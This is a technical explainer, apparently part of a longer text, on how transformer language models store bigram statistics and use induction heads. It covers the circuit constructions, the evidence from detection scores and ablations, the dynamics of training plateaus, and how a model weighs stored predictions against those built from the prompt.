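The one-hot bigram circuit for GPT-2 would be about 21 times as large as the full bigram table, although it stores no bigrams. Nearly all its entries would be zeros, needed only because each token has its own dimension.

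Bietti and colleagues compress the circuit by replacing one-hot vectors with random, nearly perpendicular embeddings. The slots disappear, so the previous-token head has to mark its copies in another way. It multiplies each copied embedding by a random matrix R, which turns it into a vector nearly perpendicular to all the original embeddings. Otherwise, the induction head could not tell a position that holds A from one that follows A. The matching and copying matrices are

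W_QK = Σ_i w_E(i) (R w_E(i))ᵀ and W_OV = Σ_i w_U(i) (S w_E(i))ᵀ,

where S is another random matrix, which the induction head applies to a token before copying it. (In this notation, the full OV matrix is W_OV S.) Both are d by d matrices whatever the vocabulary size. The previous-token head's own QK matrix links each position vector to the one before it, so its contents depend on the length of the text and not on V.

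Matching takes little capacity even when the vocabulary is large. The head only has to check whether two vectors represent the same token, and one linear map can do that for every token, so the matrix does not have to store V unrelated pairs. The interference in each comparison is about 1/√d for any V.

Even a 64-dimensional head can match well. With random keys like Adler's, a single match in a 1,000-token prompt gets about 64% of the attention weight, and doubling all the attention scores raises this above 99%.

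Copying can require more dimensions. If the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the head can return a token's vector unchanged, so one map again works for all tokens. If the two matrices are unrelated, the OV matrix has to map every embedding to a different output vector. This is the one-successor storage problem from earlier, for which a full-rank matrix needs roughly 1,000 dimensions with GPT-2's vocabulary. Trained embeddings and unembeddings are partly related, which should reduce the number of dimensions needed.

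## Evidence for induction heads in trained language models

Researchers claim that models trained on ordinary text contain induction heads, that these heads copy or count the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and that they explain why a model does better at a task when its prompt contains examples. The evidence that the heads exist and copy is strong. The direct evidence that they count comes mostly from models trained on artificial sequences, and researchers disagree about how much the heads contribute to the improvement from examples.

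### How researchers detect them

The standard test for induction heads uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviors on such text. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens rules out heads that only attend to plausible next tokens.

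"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures prefix matching on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. The score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token. For copying, the paper calculates how much the head directly raises each token's logit relative to the average across tokens, and counts only above-average changes. The copying score is 1 if the head raises only the token it attends to and −1 if it raises only others.

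Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured prefix matching in the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B. Only about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

A head with a high prefix-matching score does not necessarily copy. Olsson and colleagues found that their models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that attend to the right positions but have negative copying scores. Many later studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, select heads by attention alone, so their samples may include some heads of this kind.

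### Reading the circuit from the weights

The behavioral test doesn't show how a head works. Elhage and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the weights of a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. For each pair of heads, they multiplied the second-layer head's QK matrix by the first-layer head's OV matrix and compared the size of the product with that of random matrices. Only one first-layer head had a strong connection to second-layer heads by this measure, and it attended mainly to the previous token. Several second-layer heads built their keys from its output.

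If those second-layer heads match and copy tokens, their matrices for matching and copying should both behave roughly like multiples of the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all positive. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In every one of these heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive. Elhage and colleagues had selected the heads for the size of the connection, which does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the selection did not guarantee this result.

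Positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. For example, the matrix

(−1, −3)
(2, 4)

has eigenvalues 1 and 2. But it turns the first token's one-hot vector, (1, 0), into (−1, 2), which lowers that token's own logit and raises the other's.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct check in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group also trained two-layer attention-only models, then replaced the heads' learned attention scores with simple rules. When the first-layer head attended exactly to the previous token, the model kept 99% of the benefit it got from that head. Exact matching accounted for most, but not all, of the induction head's benefit. A rule that attended only to the first token and to exact matches kept about 65% of it, and including matches on the last two tokens added another 10 percentage points.

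Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that produces the same behavior. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position vectors. The induction head then shifts those positions forward by one and attends there.

### The sudden change early in training

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models at many points during training, from models with one layer to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

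"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed neither the sudden improvement nor induction heads.

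On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name reappeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared. They got worse there because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", which would also mislead a table of the bigrams in the prompt.

To test for causation and not just correlation, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each head could mix a position's key with the key of the position before it. This let a single layer match on the previous token. One-layer models then went through the sudden change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is good evidence that the improvement requires matching on the previous token, at least in small models.

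The strongest causal evidence came from ablating (removing) heads one at a time. Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero while keeping all the attention patterns from an ordinary run. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence only suggestive, because attention and feed-forward layers can interact.

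Olsson et al. did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, where the evidence was mainly timing and similarity to the small models. They had only about 15 saved copies of each large model, so they could not determine the exact order of events. They also pointed out that the sudden change might be when a model learns to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. Although the 0.4 difference stayed constant for the rest of training, the mechanisms behind it could have changed.

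Some induction heads in the large models did more than repeat text. One attended to corresponding words across English, French and German sentences. Another handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines of the same category. Such a head could label a new example by copying the label of a similar one.

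### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova tested whether induction heads help models learn from examples in the prompt (few-shot learning). In one task, the prompt contains four-letter sequences, with those such as X H X H labeled "Foo" and random ones labeled "Bar", and the model has to label a new sequence. They took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average output on other text. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

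The table shows accuracy on this task with ten examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Heads changed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Top 3%, with only their induction attention blocked | 58.7% | 61.2% |

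For the last row, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked part of their attention. When the current token was a label, line break or colon, the heads could not attend to tokens that had followed earlier ones like it. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM it did more. The damage therefore seems to come from losing this attention pattern rather than some other function of the same heads.

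On ordinary language tasks, the researchers compared accuracy with ten examples and with none. In Llama, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut the benefit of examples by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment test, removing the induction heads left the model slightly less accurate with examples than without. But on a hate-speech test, removing induction heads from Llama did not reduce the benefit much more than removing random ones.

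*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect on artificial token sequences. When the researchers removed all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

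### The case for function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, drive few-shot learning. A function-vector head produces a vector that represents the task, such as "give the antonym". To find these heads, they average each head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task, insert that average into a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled, and measure how much it helps the model produce the correct answer.

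One study compared attention heads' induction and function-vector scores in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. The scores are still related. In most models, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

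Removing induction heads might therefore also remove heads that represent the task. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy greatly, and the gap between the effects of removing each type widened with model size.

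The results reversed under a loss measure like that of Olsson and colleagues. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than function-vector heads did, though the gap between the two kinds of heads shrank as models grew. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues noted both meanings and chose the loss measure because it is more general, but acknowledged that it does not isolate specific abilities.

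The findings for the smallest models are harder to reconcile. Below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head affected the loss measure little more than removing random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads were crucial in small models. Among other differences between the experiments, Olsson and colleagues got their clearest results from models without feed-forward layers, and they removed one head at a time with attention patterns held fixed.

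Crosbie and Shutova did not control for function-vector heads, so some of the damage they measured may have come from removing those heads. Their attention-blocking test does not rule this out, because a head that identifies the task may also depend on the labels in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt's method, on the other hand, leaves intact the heads that score highly on both measures, and these may do useful copying. Their results therefore show only that the remaining induction heads are mostly dispensable for few-shot tasks, and copying may still play a part.

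The choice of tasks probably matters too. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the answer is always one of a few labels already in the prompt, which a copying head can supply. Antonym and translation tasks often have answers that are not in the prompt, and a head that only copies tokens cannot produce those answers.

Ablating a finished model also reveals little about what its heads did during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Some function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but they found no induction heads that had earlier had high function-vector scores. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism, but also consider that these heads may perform both functions.

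The largest model in these ablation experiments has 20 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has in its lookup tables alone. If the trend with size continues, induction heads may matter even less for few-shot accuracy in models that large, but this is an extrapolation.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Translation also shows why copying one token at a time is too narrow a description, since a word may take several tokens in one language and a different number in another. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models have heads that copy tokens and separate heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy whole words or names.

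They identified both kinds of head by their effect on predictions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran a model on a repeated random sequence, saved a head's output just before a repeated token, and inserted it into a prompt without the repetition. If that token became more likely, the head was copying tokens. To find concept heads, they used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that raised the probability of "ax" before the model had read "w" was probably carrying the whole word.

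Just before a word reappears, token heads attend to the first token of its earlier occurrence, as the induction circuit requires, while concept heads tend to attend to its last token, where the model has processed the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head in turn and asked the models to copy or translate lists of ten words. Without its token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy random tokens but could still translate. Removing its concept heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy exactly. It could copy English words after either removal, because either kind of head can do this. The other two newer models behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia gave less clear results.

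With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Both models did not reproduce the exact sequence of tokens but kept much of its meaning, so a model can reuse material from its prompt without a token-level bigram table.

Another experiment separated the roles of concept heads and function-vector heads. When Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, Llama-2-7B produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the function-vector heads' outputs instead changed the output language but kept the original word's meaning. The two sets of heads overlap, however, since the head with the highest concept-copying score in both Llama models was also the strongest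 function-vector head.

### Copying or counting

To build a table of the prompt's bigram statistics, a head must count every earlier continuation of the current token instead of copying one. The clearest evidence that transformers learn to do this comes from artificial data, including the Markov chains that D'Angelo and colleagues used.

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on richer sequences generated by random finite automata, which are simple machines that move between hidden states and emit symbols. Each prompt contained several strings from one automaton, and the models had to predict strings from automata they had not seen in training. The transformers' predictions were close to those of smoothed n-gram models fitted to the prompt. The transformers also developed "n-gram heads", which match several previous tokens instead of one, and their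 internal vectors encoded n-gram counts better than those of other architectures.

Akyürek and colleagues then built such heads into language models by hand and trained the models on ordinary text. This lowered perplexity by up to 6.7% in models with 340 million parameters, so counts from the prompt are evidently useful for predicting natural language. But because the researchers designed the heads, the result does not show that ordinary language models learn to count by themselves.

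Transformers can also learn more than counting. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained them on sequences drawn from 16 symbols. Each symbol stood for a hidden pair of values, and each value followed its own bigram table. The tables and the assignment of symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, add-one counting of symbol pairs would lose 0.124 bits per token compared with a predictor that knew the true probabilities. Two-layer transformers lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs. Eight-layer models with more training lost only 0.040, almost matching the best possible result of 0.038, so they must have used the hidden structure as well.

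The experiments above show that heads in models trained on natural language copy tokens, but they do not test whether those heads estimate conditional frequencies. In a repeated random sequence, each token normally has the same successor every time, so copying the latest successor and counting all of them give the same answer. Feucht and colleagues' scores have the same limitation. Crosbie and Shutova's prompts contain competing labels, but accuracy measures only which label the model ranks highest, not whether its probability matches its frequency. The Redwood experiment comes closest to testing this because its simple rule attends to exact matches throughout the text, but it measured loss rather than agreement with the counts.

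A more direct test would vary how often B and C follow A in the prompt, then check both the head's attention and the model's probabilities. Both checks are needed because even if the head attends equally to every match, the model still has to convert the attention weights to log-probabilities.

In natural text, a head may also predict better by using more than bigram counts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* points out that tokens such as "the", "San" and "New" often have several successors within one text. If an article mentions New York ten times and New Orleans twice, a bigram count favors "York" after every "New", even in a paragraph about Louisiana. A head that also matches the surrounding words can do better there by giving "Orleans" more weight.

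## How training produces the two lookups and how the model weighs them

Bietti and colleagues designed an artificial task that requires both a stored table and a prompt table. They generated each text from a bigram table for the 65 characters in a sample of Shakespeare, except after a few trigger characters. Each trigger is always followed by the same output character, chosen at random for that text. Two-layer models learned to predict these output characters, but one-layer models did not.

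### The stored table comes first

To track how each part learns, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model. They froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and trained only four: a linear feed-forward matrix, the QK matrices of the previous-token head and the induction head, and the induction head's output matrix.

When all four trained together, the feed-forward matrix quickly came close to the bigram table. The induction head took much longer to form.

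The researchers ran a second experiment to find the cause of the delay. They removed the feed-forward matrix, trained the model only on repeated triggers, and froze different matrices for the first 300 iterations. The QK matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix still learned to copy the right characters while the QK matrices were frozen, although the model predicted poorly because its attention was spread over the whole text.

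### Why the output weights must come before attention

The gradient of the loss explains this order. Suppose a matrix maps the current token's embedding to a vector that the unembedding turns into logits, and the model currently gives token j a probability of q(j|i) after token i. One step of gradient descent adds the following to the matrix for every pair of tokens:

η × P(i) × (P(j|i) − q(j|i)) × w_U(j) w_E(i)ᵀ.

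Here η is the learning rate and P(i) is how often token i occurs. The result is a sum of outer products, like the W_F formula for storing the table in a feed-forward layer. From the first step, every term pushes the prediction towards the bigram table, and the changes stop when q equals P.

Attention has no such direct route. If a head gives position s a weight of a_s, a small increase in that position's score changes the logit of token j in proportion to

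a_s × (v_s(j) − v̄(j)),

where v_s(j) is what position s would add to the logit with all the attention, and v̄(j) is what the head adds now. If the output matrix is zero, both terms are zero and the QK matrix has no gradient. If the output matrix is random, the differences are not zero, but they favour the right token no more often than a wrong one.

The output matrix can learn even while attention is uniform, because a trigger's output character is unusually common in its text. Suppose a trigger has occurred four times in the first 100 characters, and the 96 characters that aren't its outputs are spread evenly over the alphabet. The output character makes up about 5.5% of the text, compared with 1.5% for a typical character. The overrepresented character differs from text to text, but it is always the right answer, so the gradient strengthens copying for every character.

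Once copying works, attending to the right character raises that character's logit, which gives the induction head's QK matrix a useful gradient. The previous-token head can then learn in the same way. Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, are enough to build the circuit in an idealised setting with unlimited data.

The previous-token head learns early positions much faster than late ones. According to *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, the link from position t to the one before it grows roughly in proportion to the probability that a trigger first appears at position t − 1, divided by t. Both that probability and 1/t are small for late positions. In the paper's experiments, models trained on 256-token texts failed to learn most of these links beyond position 128.

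Encoding the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions fixed this, because the head learns a single "one step back" rule for the whole text. More than 90% of the desired links formed. But the model stores the link separately for each token, so the circuit does not work for tokens that did not appear in training.

Bietti and colleagues also found that the induction head formed more slowly with fewer triggers, with rare ones, or with triggers that changed from text to text. They suspect that having fewer or rarer triggers slows learning in the output matrix, because it gets fewer examples to learn from, and that changing the triggers slows learning in the QK matrices, because they have more tokens to match.

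### Early weights as corpus statistics

Bietti and colleagues froze much of their model, but Im and colleagues find a similar order in attention-only transformers with all the matrices training at once on natural text. Their formula for the output matrix, which here acts as the unembedding, is the frequency-weighted version of the bigram table given earlier. They derive the other matrices by combining this table with a second, the context table, which records how often each token appears anywhere before another. In a collection of children's stories, "pond" and "lake" score highly as context for "fish".

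The value matrix is a product of the two tables. The QK matrix also uses a measure of how interchangeable two tokens are, based on how often the same tokens precede them. "Happy" and "sad" score highly by this measure. The QK matrix gives an earlier token a high score if its presence helps predict the token after the current one.

After s steps of gradient descent from zero, the main terms are proportional to

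- sη for the output matrix,
- s(s − 1)/2 × η² for the value matrices, and
- (3 × C(s, 4) + 2 × C(s, 3)) × η⁴ for the QK matrices, where C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from s.

The output matrix therefore changes at the first step, the value matrices at the second and the QK matrices at the third. After five steps with a learning rate of 0.005, the three factors are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002. These factors multiply different matrices, so they don't measure relative size exactly, but attention clearly changes slowly at first.

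The proof assumes one-hot embeddings, no feed-forward layers, very small initial weights and gradients computed from the whole dataset. It also covers only a short period of training, which ends after five steps for the three-layer model that Im and colleagues trained on 200-token texts at this learning rate.

The formulas stayed accurate for far longer than that. The close match described earlier for the output matrix also held for the value and QK matrices.

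But these formulas do not describe an induction circuit, because they give every layer the same weights. The circuit needs one layer to find the previous token and another to match it, so the layers have to diverge before it can form. Im and colleagues compared an early, a middle and a late layer in Pythia 1.4B, and the heads in the middle layer were the first to diverge from one another.

### Why the loss stalls

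Edelman and colleagues generated each training text from a new random bigram table over two or three tokens, so the model couldn't rely on a stored table and had to work out each one from the text. The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each token had occurred in the prompt, and finally predicted from the prompt's bigrams. The loss hardly changed for a long time during the second stage and then dropped suddenly.

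On a long text generated from the three-token table, predicting uniformly gives a loss of 1.099, predicting from token frequencies gives 1.085, and predicting from the bigram table gives 0.978. The loss of a model that goes through the same stages would level off near the first two values before reaching the third.

Counting single tokens seems to delay the better solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on texts whose token frequencies carried no useful information, they skipped the long plateau and learned faster, even when tested on the original kind of text.

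They explain the delay with a reduced model that has only a matrix for matching tokens and a list of weights for how far back to look. The first gradient step changes the matching matrix in the right direction, increasing its diagonal entries about four times as much as the others. The look-back weights initially move the wrong way, favouring the current position. If the matching matrix is still nearly uniform, the model then just counts tokens. The weight for looking one position back becomes the largest only after the second gradient step.

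Varre and colleagues show that such plateaus arise from the loss itself. Suppose A follows B with probability 0.7 if the token before B was A and 0.3 if it was C, and both cases are equally common. A model that uses only the current token does best by predicting 0.5, which is 0.2 too low in the first case and 0.2 too high in the second. The weights that could tell the two cases apart are switched off, so training combines the two errors when it updates the remaining weights, and they cancel.

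Varre and colleagues prove a general version of this. In a simplified two-layer transformer, they construct weights that count continuations of the last k − 1 tokens when the next token depends on more than those. The gradient at these weights approaches zero as the texts get longer and the attention gets sharper. They call such solutions near-stationary points because the gradient reaches zero only in the limit.

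The experiment used texts in which each token depended on the previous two. During one plateau, both first-layer heads attended to the previous token, so the second head added nothing. Then one head began attending to the token before that, and the loss dropped.

The theorem does not cover how long a plateau lasts or how training leaves it. Gibson and colleagues address both questions for the step from token counts to bigram counts. As described earlier, they reduce the circuit to two numbers, δ for attention to the previous token and β for matching. Each is nearly useless while the other is zero, so when both are zero, their gradients are approximately zero.

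Two weak statistical effects start δ and β growing. In a text from a random bigram table, the next token is slightly more likely than chance to equal the one before the current token, which favours looking one step back and raises δ. And if some token usually follows the current one, the text before that token's earlier occurrences contains slightly more copies of the current token than usual, which raises β. Both numbers grow slowly until they are large enough to reinforce each other, and then the loss falls steeply.

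Gibson and colleagues tested this by replacing the second-to-last token in each text with a random draw, which removes the first effect. As their theory predicts, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts that the plateau lengthens with the text, roughly in proportion to N / log N for texts of N tokens when the model trains only on the last prediction. Doubling the text from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens would make the plateau about 1.8 times as long. These predictions hold for plain gradient descent but not for the more elaborate optimisers that language models use.

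### A minimum that can trap a one-layer model

Training can also plateau when the model is learning a stored table, and in one case the model may never leave the plateau. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) trained one-layer transformers on texts of 0s and 1s generated from a single fixed table, in which a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability p and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability q. The model needs only the current token to predict the next one.

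The models learned the table when p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, but models with tied embeddings often failed to learn it when p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Those that failed gave 1 a probability of about 0.38 at every position, which is its overall frequency, instead of 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. Their loss was 0.666, compared with 0.619 for the table.

Makkuva and colleagues prove that a tied model has a local minimum at this solution whenever p + q > 1, so no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A tied direct path fails to store the table under exactly the same condition, because the earlier rule for tied embeddings requires (1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ pq, which simplifies to p + q ≤ 1.

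The trapped model has an embedding close to zero. Making it slightly larger raises the predicted probability that the current token repeats. This increases the loss when p + q exceeds 1, because the tokens then tend to alternate. The feed-forward layer can reverse this effect, so a correct solution exists, but small changes do not reach it.

Without weight tying, the same point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions, and the models learned the table. Tied models with two or more layers also learned it, after their loss plateaued at the level achieved by predicting from token frequencies alone.

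Adding layers did not help with every table. When each token depended only on the one two places back, models of every depth that Makkuva and colleagues tried kept predicting the overall token frequencies unless the researchers limited how far back attention could reach. A one-layer model needed a limit of roughly 50 tokens.

### The order in real pretraining

Language models trained on ordinary text also start with simple statistics. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared the predictions of four models with overall token frequencies throughout training. All four models moved towards these frequencies early on and then away from them. Bigrams describe the predictions best at a later stage, and longer sequences do so after that.

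Simple statistics still influence models' predictions late in training. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, models at that stage give common words more probability than the preceding four words justify. Smaller models rely more on word frequency, and larger ones rely more on longer sequences. The bigram subnetworks described earlier also persist.

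*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia 12B on texts generated from the bigram table of its own training data. From about training step 8,000 of 143,000, the model's loss fell over the course of each text. The model had already stored this table, so it did not need to build a new one from the text. It probably detected that only the current token helped predict the next one and relied more on its stored bigrams.

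For the prompt table, the best evidence from ordinary text concerns when induction heads appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with many combinations of batch size B (the number of texts in each training step) and text length C. Induction heads began to form after about

574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

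tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads start to form after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens at each step, the formula gives about 820 million tokens, or step 390. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in Pythia around step 1,000. This fits reasonably well, since the formula gives the point where the rise begins.

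Induction heads also depend on repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues selected subsets of web text in which fewer passages contained a repeated bigram. This made the heads weaker but did not significantly change when they started to form. The heads did not form when only 30% of passages contained repeats, or when the texts were 16 tokens or shorter. In experiments with artificial data, the outcome depended mainly on how often bigrams repeated and how reliable the repetitions were.

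Bietti and colleagues needed triggers because, in text generated from one fixed bigram table, the stored table is already the best predictor, so learning an induction head would not reduce the training loss.

### When the two tables disagree

The feed-forward layer and the induction head both add to the residual stream, so the simplest way to combine their predictions is to add their logits. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* works this out for a two-layer transformer with a stored table and an ideal induction head. The logit for token j after token i is approximately

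log P(j|i) + τ × (the fraction of earlier i's that j followed),

where τ is the strength of the induction head's output.

In the prompt C A C A C A B A, C has followed A twice and B once. The stored row for A is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and the prompt row is (0, 0.33, 0.67). The result depends on τ:

| Strength τ | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
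| 5 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

C overtakes B when τ is about 3.8. A name that never appeared in training needs a larger τ. If the stored probability of "Quorle" after "Tamsin" is 0.00001 and some other token has 0.5, τ must exceed 10.8 for "Quorle" to overtake that token, even if "Quorle" has followed "Tamsin" every time in the context.

A weakness of this rule is that it uses proportions and ignores counts. A pair that has occurred once gets the same boost as one that has occurred fifty times without exception, although fifty occurrences are much better evidence.

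Trained models are more selective. If the triggers are the same in every text, the model can omit their rows from the stored table, so that only the induction head predicts what follows them. If the triggers vary, the model has to determine each time whether the current token is a trigger. Bietti and colleagues observed that their model usually followed the induction head, but tended to follow the stored table when the token the head copied was among the table's top predictions.

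A short calculation suggests why this is sensible. Suppose one character in ten is a trigger, and the current character has occurred once before, followed by x. If the stored probability of x is 0.001, an ordinary character would rarely be followed by x, so the probability that this one is a trigger rises from 10% to 63%, and the best prediction gives x a probability of about 0.63. If the stored probability is 0.3, the pair is unremarkable, so the probability of a trigger falls to 0.6%, and the best prediction for x is 0.304, almost the same as the stored value.

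A sum of two fixed terms cannot make this distinction, so a later layer has to use the induction head's output as evidence. Bietti and colleagues suspect that their feed-forward matrix learned to do this when it drifted away from the pure bigram table late in training.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* also tested conflicting evidence within the prompt, using a two-layer model trained on pairs of capitals and countries. In the test prompts, one capital was followed sometimes by one wrong country and sometimes by another. The model usually chose the country that had appeared more often, and its preference switched when the two were about equally frequent.

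Sometimes the model answered from its stored table instead. It did this more often when the two countries were tied, as the formula predicts, because each country then gets only half of τ. But it also did this more often when one country had almost all the occurrences, which the formula does not explain.

### Trimming the feed-forward weights

If the stored table is in the feed-forward layers, weakening them should make the model rely more on the prompt. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, tested this on a variant of the trigger task. Half the time, the trigger's usual output followed it, and half the time, a generic character that was the same in every text followed it. This imitates the choice after "John gave a book to", where "the" is always plausible but a name from the text may be better.

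The trained model correctly gave the generic character a probability of about 0.5. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the text's own output character a probability of about 0.98. The induction head had learned to attend only to the places where that character followed the trigger and to ignore those where the generic one did. It therefore supplied only what the feed-forward layer did not, rather than the full prompt table, in which each character would have a probability of about 0.5.

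The gradient pushes the layers towards this division of labour. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, so a few texts are enough to link it to the generic character. The attention layer initially receives an average over the whole text, which dilutes the signal by a factor of about V. Chen, Bruna and Bietti prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, the attention layer's value matrix needs a number of texts roughly proportional to V to learn the same link reliably.

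They then tested Pythia 1B. Removing whole layers would damage a real model too much, so they used an existing method that replaces selected feed-forward matrices with low-rank approximations. This lowered the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. In 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", it raised the probability of the right name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the".

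Only the second test is a conflict between stored statistics and the prompt. "Spain" does not appear in the first prompt, so the trimmed model must have taken it from its weights too. The second prompt has no earlier "to Mary" for an induction head to use, and other attention heads copy the name instead. The results do show that feed-forward weights promote common continuations such as "the". Pythia learned these early. It predicted "the" in such sentences from about step 10 and preferred the right name only after step 2,000.

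Trimming does not always improve accuracy. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example, but accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3% with the standard eight. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight.

### Recognising a stored table or building a new one

The models that Gibson and colleagues trained could either build a bigram table from the prompt or memorise a set of tables and recognise from the prompt which one applied. Which method they used depended on K, the number of random bigram tables used to generate the training texts. Identifying a memorised table takes less text than estimating one, so memorising gives a lower training loss, but it fails on texts from a new table.

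Nearly all the models began by counting single tokens and then diverged:

- Below about 94 tables, the models memorised them and never formed an induction head.
- Between about 94 and 7,000, they built prompt tables first and later switched to memorised ones.
- Above about 7,000, they should continue to build prompt tables however long they train.

The upper figure is an extrapolation. The switch to memorised tables took longer as K grew, and Gibson and colleagues estimated the value of K at which it would take infinitely long. They suggest that this limit reflects how many tables the model can encode in its weights and retrieve.

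The lower threshold depends on how quickly each circuit becomes accurate. Both circuits contribute to the same prediction, and whichever is more accurate early on gets more of the weight and more of the gradient, which holds the other back. With 94 tables, some of the 64 models that differed only in their random starting weights formed an induction head quickly, and the rest never did.

Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing down the learning of attention to the previous token roughly doubled the threshold, although the model could still represent the same solutions. Giving the second feed-forward layer information about which table had generated each text made memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold.
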